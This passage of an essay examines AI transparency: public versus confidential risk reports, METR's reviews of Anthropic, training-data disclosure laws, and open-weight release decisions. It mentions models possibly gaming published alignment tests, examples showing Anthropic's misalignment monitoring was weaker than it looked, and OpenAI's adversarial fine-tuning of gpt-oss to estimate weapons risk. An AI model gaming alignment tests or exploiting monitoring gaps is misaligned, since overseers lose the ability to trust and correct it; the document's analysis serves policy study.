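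Courts have long recognised duties to warn people of danger, even people who never dealt with the party that knew about it. In California's *Tarasoff* case, a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The state's supreme court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim, even if the victim was never their patient. Someone who has never used an AI model is in a similar position if its developer knows that the model endangers them.

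The same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without naming one. The county released him, and within a day he killed a child. The court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because there was no identifiable victim and the judges doubted that a general warning would have made people much safer.

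This distinction works well for AI incidents. Anthropic knew which organisations its models had broken into. Once notified, those organisations could look for damage and secure their systems, so their claim to a warning is strong. But if a model might help someone start a pandemic, everyone is a potential victim, and no one can do much about it alone. Raz holds that a duty must make a significant difference to the interest that grounds it, so a general right to be warned of such risks looks doubtful.

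The public has a better claim, however, because people can do more together. Raz derived a government's duty to publish its plans from the old right to take part in politics. Voters who learn that companies consider their own models dangerous can demand stricter rules, and they can't do this if only the companies and a state office know. Vredenburgh's argument for explanations applies to any institution that people can't reasonably avoid, so it covers AI companies as well as governments. A woman who has never used a chatbot could still be caught in a pandemic that an AI model helped cause. She hasn't accepted the company's terms of service and may have gained nothing from its products, so the company can't claim that she agreed to the risk.

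Voters can leave the details of safety reports to the regulators they appoint. But they also have to judge whether those regulators are doing their job, and for that they need some information from other sources.

### Unread reports and confidential ones

Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into appointment software used by 400 hospitals. It could disclose this in a public report that nobody reads, or it could tell the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The office could then call the hospitals, 380 of which fix the software within a week. The confidential report clearly does more good, but the patients whose records were at risk never learn of the risk.

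If citizens are entitled to check on the company, page 140 can satisfy that claim even if nobody reads it. They can look it up whenever they like, just as they can look up the record of a parliamentary debate that hardly anyone followed. But the page fails as a warning, because a warning has to reach people in time to help them, and the hospitals could justly complain that the developer had buried it.

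The confidential report protects the patients but doesn't meet this second claim. SB 53 partly makes up for that with the state's annual summary. A voter could learn from it how many incidents there had been, but because the summary is anonymous, she couldn't tell which company to blame. In this example, the developer could satisfy everyone by publishing the finding once the hospitals had fixed their software. That doesn't work when the information stays dangerous, or when the company wants to keep it from competitors.

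The usual compromise is partial disclosure, in which the public gets less detail or only selected recipients get full detail. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's.

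In an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report using the company's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

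A careful member of the public who read all 186 pages would therefore have thought better of the monitoring than the reviewers did. There may have been good reasons to withhold the examples, since knowing what the monitoring misses would help anyone who wants to evade it. The arrangement did fairly well on the consequentialist test. The reviewers saw the examples, the company heard their criticism, and the public learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked without learning how to evade it.

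It did less well on the rights-based ground. In CK's case, a court could order the company to hand over its formula, and would then decide how much she could see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from what Anthropic gave them, and the company had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But Anthropic could have chosen otherwise, and if people have a claim to know how dangerous a model is, that claim shouldn't depend on the developer's permission.

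METR negotiated better terms for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

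Readers have to take most of this on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that is a mistake while the science is so young. An accountant can audit a company in private because there are settled standards for what the accounts should contain. For the risk of losing control of AI, there is no agreement yet on what to measure, and Cotra argues that people can't develop standards if they have to rely on judgments they can't inspect. METR's finding that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations gives her some support, since other readers might well reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

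Cotra's argument is consequentialist and supports more disclosure than Anthropic allows. Anthropic's reply would also be consequentialist, since the company claims that publication would speed up its rivals. Settling the disagreement would require comparing the value of better standards with the harm of faster competitors, but Anthropic's redactions include the evidence for that harm. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would at least give the federal government a closer look at how companies use AI to develop new models.

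### Whether publicity makes reports less honest

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether publishing more gives readers more information. She argued that people who know the public will see everything they write may "massage the truth", as when head teachers write references too bland to be informative.

Anthropic's August report may be an example. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"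 would have been more informative. The public sentence wasn't false, but it left out the company's uncertainty. A company might omit such doubts to look safer or just to keep a summary short, and a single example can't show which.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who have to justify themselves to non-experts may stop acting on reasons that only experts can appreciate. For years, for example, Charity Navigator rated American charities mainly by how much of each donation reached the people it was for. This seemed sensible to donors, including Nguyen, but charities competed to cut their overheads, and some could no longer afford the specialists they needed.

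An AI company's safety team could likewise run the tests that outsiders understand instead of the ones it finds most informative. It might also improve its results without improving its models. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught companies' models to do well on the published alignment tests. The Transparency Index creates a similar incentive, because a company can earn points with easy disclosures and leave out the awkward ones.

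The same August report also contains evidence against O'Neill. Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. An evasive company would hardly have included this. The Next Web considers it the most serious disclosure in the report, although most press coverage led with something else. Because the report was public, a journalist could go through it and find what other journalists had passed over, which a confidential report wouldn't have allowed.

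SB 53 gives companies another reason to be frank by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. It may even encourage vague writing, because vague statements are hard to prove false. The confidential summaries are a better answer to O'Neill. A company that can write candidly to the Office of Emergency Services has less reason to fear being misunderstood, and an official who has read both versions will notice if the public one is much more optimistic.

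Nguyen compares transparency to a rough medicine, worth taking when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. Both conditions hold when a company judges the dangers of a product it wants to sell. His objection to transparency is also weaker when the readers are experts, as many readers of a 186-page risk report must be, because a safety team can give them its real reasons and expect them to understand.

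If O'Neill is largely right anyway, the two grounds support different policies. Suppose officials compared five years of public and confidential reports and found that companies admitted twice as many problems in confidence and fixed more of them as a result. If public reporting also made companies more guarded with the state, a consequentialist would have a good case for ending it. But if the woman who can't opt out of a pandemic has a claim to an honest account of the risk, companies that publish evasive reports are failing to meet it, and she can demand better ones.

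## Disclosure of training data in California and Europe

California's AB 2013 has required developers to disclose a summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. The EU's AI Act has had a similar rule for new models since August 2025. SB 53, another California law, has no such requirement. A summary may be enough for someone choosing between two chatbots, but an illustrator is unlikely to learn from it whether a company copied her drawings.

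Before either law was passed, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset come with a document like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what it is unsuitable for. Most of the questions help developers choose data, but a few concern the people in the data. These include whether people consented to the collection and whether they can withdraw their consent, which neither law requires developers to disclose.

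### What each law requires

AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, lists twelve topics that developers of generative AI must cover on their websites. It applies to systems released to Californians since 2022. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download. In Europe, developers of general-purpose models must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For models released before August 2025, they have until August 2027.

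| Item | California's AB 2013 | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Their sources or owners | Names and links for large public datasets, a general description of most others |
| Scraped websites | No separate item | Crawlers used, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) |
| Bought or licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for what type of content |
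| Copyright | Whether the datasets include protected material | How the developer respects rightsholders' opt-outs |
| Personal data | Whether the datasets include personal information | Whether the developer used data from its own users, and from which products |
| Size | Number of data points, in general ranges | One of three broad ranges per type of content |
| AI-generated data | Whether the developer used it | Also which models produced it |
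| Cleaning | Whether the developer modified the data, and why | How it removed illegal content |
| Updates | Before each substantial modification | Every six months, or sooner after a significant change |
| Penalty | None in the law itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law gives developers more discretion than Europe's. It requires a "high-level" summary but doesn't define the term, according to *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The state would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law against a company that published nothing.

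The EU form is more precise about websites, but not about size. Its middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so one dataset in that range can be 10,000 times the size of another. The form also does not require a list of individual works, which the European Commission reasoned would go beyond the "summary" required by the AI Act. Journalists had asked for more detail, and the European Federation of Journalists (2025) responded with a statement titled *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*.

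### How developers have complied

Developers were slow to publish the European summaries. In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found five, none from a major developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Mistral had included short passages about training data in their model documentation, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that these passages were far less detailed than the template requires.

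The Commission gained the power to fine developers on August 2, 2026, and many more summaries have appeared. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept at Trinity College Dublin, includes 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but for which the researchers found none. Seven of the 64 summaries graded so far got the top mark for usefulness. Those seven came from four developers outside the leading labs, including Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+.

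The grades are based on 242 checks, including whether a reader can find the summary, whether it is complete and whether it makes sense. They measure the quality of the documents, not whether anyone has used one to enforce a right, but some of the faults would clearly make that harder. In August the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so nobody could check whether a particular page was included. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter out illegal content, so readers couldn't tell whether it had.

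Developers with high grades often risk less by disclosing their training data. Pleias, for example, trains on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. A company that has scraped much of the web, however, gives possible plaintiffs a lead with every domain it names. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the summaries may create legal exposure for developers.

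The Californian disclosures from the leading companies also contain little detail. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into a few sources, including public material, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and AI-generated data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names only broad groups. An illustrator who reads that a company trained on "public internet data" still can't tell whether it used her drawings.

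### Authors and the list of books

If a company unlawfully copied an author's book, she may be entitled to compensation, but she can't ask for it if she doesn't know about the copying. Her claim to information derives from her copyright, in the way that Raz derives new duties from old rights. The European Commission similarly argues that rightsholders need information about training data to exercise their rights to property and to an effective legal remedy. In Europe, a company may generally copy works for data mining if it has lawful access to them and the rightsholder hasn't opted out, so an author there needs to know whether the company copied her work and whether it did so despite her opt-out.

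An illustrator often can't learn from the EU summary whether a developer used her work, even if the developer completes it honestly. Suppose a company scrapes 20 million websites, and the largest 2 million supply 90 percent of the content. Listing those 2 million would describe the data quite well, but the owners of the other 18 million wouldn't learn that their sites were scraped, and an illustrator with a small site of her own is probably one of them. If she also posts her work on a large platform, the platform might be listed, but that wouldn't show whether the company had copied her pictures from it. A summary organised by source is complete when it accounts for most of the data, but each author has a separate claim, however small.

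Public datasets have a similar threshold. The form requires developers to name one only if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public datasets they used for that type of content. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, contains about 100 gigabytes of text. If a developer trained a model on 10 terabytes of public text datasets, Books3 would make up 1 percent of them, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it.

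The rules for private data also favour secrecy. A developer need not name a dataset it got from a data broker unless the dataset is publicly known, so authors get the least help with datasets they have never heard of. For licensed data, developers need to state little more on the form than whether any licences exist, because the rightsholders are parties to those contracts and already know about them. Publishers do know, but an academic who signed over her copyright years ago may not know that the publisher has sold her book as training data.

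The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask whether they scraped a particular domain, but answering is voluntary. Its AI Office will not check whether a developer used specific works, and the Law Society of Ireland notes that in court the rightsholder must prove that the developer used her content.

A US lawsuit shows what authors can do with a list of individual works. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 the judge held that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), from The Rio Times, reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

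The settlement came with a searchable list of about 480,000 works. An author could look up her book and claim a share of roughly $3,100 per work before legal fees, or opt out and sue on her own. If her book wasn't on the list, she knew that she would get nothing from this settlement and that she kept any right to sue over that book. She could not have learned or done any of this from an entry such as "books from third-party sources."

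The list is a limited guide to training data because it covers books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries, whether or not it trained a model on each. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but many were duplicates, and others lacked the timely US copyright registration that the settlement required. A Kenyan novelist's book could therefore have been copied but not listed.

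A less detailed disclosure had helped start the case. The three authors relied on Anthropic's admission that it had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text whose makers had documented that it included Books3. So it can be enough for a developer to name its sources, if outsiders can inspect them. Naming a source doesn't help much when it is "the internet" or a private collection.

### People whose data companies used

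In 2022 an artist who goes by the name Lapine used the website Have I Been Trained? to search LAION-5B, a public collection of nearly six billion links to captioned images. She found photographs of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013 for her medical records. She had agreed to the doctor's use of the photographs, but not to their appearance on the internet or in a dataset for training AI. Benj Edwards reported her story for Ars Technica in *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set*.

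Under AB 2013, a developer that used those photographs would have to state that its data included personal information. Since nearly every large collection of web data does, the statement would be the same for almost every model. It wouldn't have helped Lapine find her photographs, which she had to do before she could ask anyone to take them down.

The EU form does more for people who use a developer's own services. Developers have to disclose whether they trained on people's conversations with their models, and which of their other services they took user data from. Someone who learns that a company trained on posts from its social network can change her settings or leave. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the form doesn't require companies to disclose any personal information. That protects people like Lapine from further exposure, but it also means they can't find out from the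 form whether their own data was used.

European law has a better tool for them. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, which CK used against the credit agency, people can ask a company whether it holds their personal data and get a copy. This fits the claim well, because the answer goes only to the person concerned. But a company with trillions of words of scraped text may be unable to tell which of several thousand people called Maria Rossi is asking, and it might have to collect more information about her to find out. Searching by image or web address is easier, but the company would still have to check who was asking, or a stalker could use the service to find out where a woman's pictures are.

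### What users are owed

Lawmakers often think of these summaries as something like nutrition labels, a comparison discussed in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). The comparison suits users of a model much better than it suits authors or people who appear in the data. A nutrition label lists how much sugar is in a biscuit for the person eating it, but it would be of little use to a farmer who wanted to know whether the factory had bought flour stolen from his mill.

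Users probably have the weakest claim of the three groups, since nobody has taken anything from them and they can often choose another product, but they do have a claim not to be deceived. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as more ethical than competing products, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Adobe had trained it partly on AI-generated images, including some from its rival Midjourney. Customers who had paid for Firefly because of how Adobe said it had trained the model could fairly complain, and one accurate line about AI-generated images would have been enough to inform them.

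The case for telling users about training data is mostly that it helps them choose a model. A school in Tallinn might want to know how much of a model's training data is in Estonian. The EU form requires a description of the languages but not percentages, so the school would do better to test the model on Estonian homework. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that disclosure lets people make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers. This argument is closer to a rights claim because, like voters' claim to know about dangerous models, it doesn't depend on whether someone uses the product.

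### What outsiders find in open data

The consequentialist case for disclosure is mainly that outsiders can examine the data on everyone's behalf. A brief supporting AB 2013, summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), warns that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", where questions from a public test leak into the training data and the model may then repeat memorised answers.

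Contamination can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model can really solve 60 percent of the problems on a 1,000-question medical test, but 200 of the questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It gets those 200 right, plus 480 of the other 800, so a hospital would see a score of 68 percent. To catch this, a researcher has to search the training data for the questions, which a summary that mentions "educational websites" doesn't allow. Researchers can run such searches for the models of the nonprofit Ai2, which publishes its training text.

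Open data has also allowed researchers to find biases. In *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found that ordinary words such as "Latina" brought up pornographic images in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. A model trained on such pairs of words and pictures may reproduce the association, and its users would have no way of knowing where it came from.

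The most serious discovery came in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel used the dataset's own scores for sexual content to select likely links, then had software compare the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images so that he didn't have to view them. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand.

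LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it within days. It worked with child protection groups to remove 2,236 links and released a cleaned version in August 2024. That month the company Runway took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator trained on LAION data. But people had been downloading the generator for almost two years, and nobody could recall those copies.

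This is strong evidence that open data lets outsiders find problems its creators missed. It's weaker evidence that LAION's data was worse than anyone else's, because Thiel couldn't run the same check on other companies' private datasets. LAION took most of the blame for a problem that its openness exposed, which gives the next developer a reason to keep its data private. A legal duty that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage, but California and Europe require only summaries, which are too general for Thiel to have found any of the images.

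### The case for publishing everything, and who would object

If researchers need the data itself, a consequentialist might want every developer to publish it in full, as LAION did. Publishing the data helped Thiel, but it could also have helped people looking for abuse images, since some of the links still worked. He reported the links to child protection organisations and didn't publish them. The children in those images had an overwhelming claim not to have more people led to the images.

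Other people in the data have weaker claims of the same kind. In 2024 Human Rights Watch examined a tiny fraction of LAION-5B and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children. Some captions or web addresses gave the child's name, and it was possible to work out where and when some of the photographs were taken. Many came from family blogs that hardly anyone would otherwise have come across. Although each photograph was already public, listing the links in a searchable collection makes it much easier for a stranger to find a particular child.

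Partial disclosure avoids most of this harm. Developers could open their data to approved researchers, who would search it for illegal images, biases and test questions, and publish their findings without naming anyone. A consequentialist should favor this because it would keep most of the benefit of full publication while exposing the Brazilian children far less.

If researchers had confidential access to the data, one who found a novelist's book there couldn't tell her. If she has a claim to know, the developer still owes her that information.

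The claim holds even when an answer would improve nothing for anyone else. Imagine a poet whose only collection sold 90 copies and went out of print in 1998. A developer downloaded it from a pirate site, and later deleted it. If the developer tells her, she can claim $3,000. No model gets better or safer, and nobody finds a bias. She gains $3,000 and the company loses $3,000, so on the consequentialist test the two roughly cancel out, and the legal costs turn the result into a small loss. (The poet probably needs the money more than the company does, but that is an argument for giving it to poor poets in general.)

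A consequentialist can reply that payments like this discourage piracy and encourage people to write. But a $1.5 billion fine paid to the government would have discouraged Anthropic just as much, and a grant scheme could support writers more efficiently than paying people whose works happened to be in a pirate library. Neither would require a list of 480,000 works. The list makes sense because the money was owed to particular people, and someone had to identify them.

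### xAI's objections to AB 2013

Developers claim rights of their own against disclosure. On December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued to stop California from enforcing it. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. The next day, xAI published a brief disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would reveal them.

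The trade-secret argument has some merit. A developer may spend a lot of money finding good data, and in a later brief xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had mostly described the industry and said little about its own practices. It had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. He denied xAI's request to block the law while the case continues.

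AB 2013 has no procedure like the one in CK's dispute, where a court weighs a company's claim to secrecy case by case. The European Commission weighed these claims in advance when it wrote its form, which gives private datasets more protection than public ones. This takes less work than a hearing for every claimant, but the same rules apply to a developer that wants to protect a clever method of selecting data and one that wants to hide a pirated library. If Raz is right that companies' interests matter only to the extent that serving them benefits people, the second developer has almost no claim to secrecy.

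A less familiar objection is that disclosure laws compel speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it also protects companies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use. Strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An intermediate test for commercial speech requires that a law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test allows a state to require purely factual, uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to its purpose and not too burdensome.

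These tests work somewhat like the threshold *T* from the first section, except that the right here belongs to the company and counts against disclosure. Under strict scrutiny, requiring a disclosure can be unlawful even if it would do a fair amount of good. Under the lenient test, almost any sensible purpose is enough to override the company's right. The intermediate test adds a condition that the consequentialist formula lacks. If a shorter summary would inform customers nearly as well, the state may be unable to demand the longer one, even if the extra detail would do slightly more good than harm.

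Bernal chose the intermediate test. He thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it gives people information for comparing AI models on the market. He said it strained credulity for xAI to claim that no customer could usefully judge a model from facts about its training data. He also rejected the argument that the law was really aimed at biased data, since the language about bias came from a supporter of the bill and the law requires no statement about bias. But he left open whether the law demands more than necessary, and thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning on this point.

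His reasoning makes customers the law's main beneficiaries. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports a similar argument from the attorney general, who calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose. This is sound legal strategy, but it means the state is defending the law on behalf of the group with the weakest claim. If California had defended AB 2013 as a way to help an author find her book in the training data and sue, the summaries would have been much less closely connected to a sale, and a judge might have applied the strict test.

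The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a fair question because the twelve topics in AB 2013 are only a minimum. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI would also endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

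A law designed around authors' claims might avoid part of this dispute. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena the relevant records if they have good reason to suspect that a developer used their works. The developer would have to answer each owner only about that owner's works, which is much closer to the disclosure courts already order in lawsuits than to a statement on a public website. Most of the company's data would also stay secret from its rivals. But researchers couldn't use the law to look for abuse images or leaked test questions, and Lapine, who wanted to know about her medical photographs, would get an answer only if she owned the copyright in them.

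## Release of model weights

Running a model requires its weights, and even a complete list of its training data wouldn't be enough. The leading American developers mostly keep their models' weights on their own computers and charge customers to send in questions. A developer can instead post the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

A hospital that pays to use a company's AI model has to send its patients' records to that company. It gets whichever version the company currently offers, and may have to start again when the company retires that version. If the hospital has the weights, it can keep the records in the building, train the model further on its own cases, and use the same version for ten years. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the benefits and risks of open models have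 the same causes. More people can get such a model, adapt it and run it privately, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back.

### Inspecting a model and having one

Most of the disclosures discussed so far were documents, such as an explanation of a credit score or a list of pirated books. Releasing weights gives people the model itself. Those who download it may learn something about how it works, but they can also use it for things its developer would never have agreed to.

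Inspecting a model requires less access than using it independently of its developer. A researcher may have to examine a model's weights, which she can't see through a paid service, to find out why it favours one group of borrowers. But the developer could let her study them on its premises without giving her a copy. A hospital that wants to use the model independently of the developer needs its own copy.

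People can learn little from the weights alone. They are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read, and they don't reveal what data the developer used. A developer can therefore publish them and still score poorly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most such models because their developers keep the training data and process to themselves. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI produced the framework jointly.

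### Why release cannot be undone

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public forum, and people could share copies without asking Meta. People could also keep sharing copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway withdrew it.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can release them later, but it can never undo a release. It also can't reliably repair a released model. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its paid service can fix it for every customer at once, whereas people who downloaded the weights keep the fault until they choose to replace their copy. Filters that block requests for help with weapons often run on the company's computers and don't come with the download.

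Because release is permanent, a consequentialist should compare releasing now with both releasing later and never releasing. Suppose an open model would bring benefits of $100 million a year for five years, with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of $500 million − $200 million = $300 million, which is better than never releasing it. But if a year of private testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer should wait. It would lose a year's benefits, then have a 99 percent chance of releasing a safe model worth $400 million, for an expected value of $396 million. If the tests would catch a dangerous model only half the time, waiting is worth about $298 million, so releasing now is slightly better.

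### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible prose. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only a version with 124 million weights. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. The company released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

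Outside researchers used the intervening months to study the risks. A team at Cornell found that people rated the full model's articles 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the next largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

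OpenAI never fully controlled the timing of the release. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own version of the full model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version, which had required about $50,000 of computing.

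GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so delaying its release probably prevented very little. That doesn't make the delay a mistake, because nobody could be sure of this in February, and the public lost little by waiting nine months. The strongest argument against the delay is that two graduates could reproduce the model for $50,000, so it was never going to stay secret.

### OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025

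OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. By then the main fear had shifted from fake news to weapons and hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first asked whether an attacker could modify the larger model to make it highly capable at biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

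In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of releasing gpt-oss's weights. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget of over a million dollars, then trained the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could and kept that version private. In biology, this version did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on every internal test but one. It also did worse than o3 at hacking, and neither model could break into a simulated network without hints. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

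Gpt-oss also added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as the version OpenAI was going to release. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was small, and their findings contributed to the decision to publish. They admitted the results were noisy. They had not given rival models the same dangerous training, so they may have underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated the marginal risk.

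OpenAI had much better evidence for this decision than it had in 2019. But Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could make open models very dangerous. If every developer releases a model when it scores no more than three points above the best open one, ten releases could raise the best open score by 30 points. So developers also have to ask how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, as OpenAI did with its first question.

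In 2025 none of the models Wallace and colleagues tested came close to the High level in hacking. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI keeps Astra's weights private, but open models have tended to catch up with closed ones.

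### Chinese models and policy in late 2026

Chinese companies now make the strongest open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many of them started by building on Meta's Llama. By July 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was rapidly closing the gap with the best closed models, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). By then, analysts were also warning that China might tighten its rules.

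The Chinese government hasn't settled on a policy so far. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source. Some observers concluded that the government had decided to accept the risks, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi's next item was to "ensure security and controllability". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had not banned these models by mid-October, though it was restricting them in other ways, such as through government purchasing. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, acting as a group, asked the White House not to restrict access to the Chinese models, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

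Some Chinese developers have set limits of their own. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, much as OpenAI had released GPT-2. Vetted security partners tested it first, then customers could use it as a service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its future models into three tiers (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026). Under the policy, DeepSeek assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

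| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the leading closed ones | Comparison with the company's "red lines", steps to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and written evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines |

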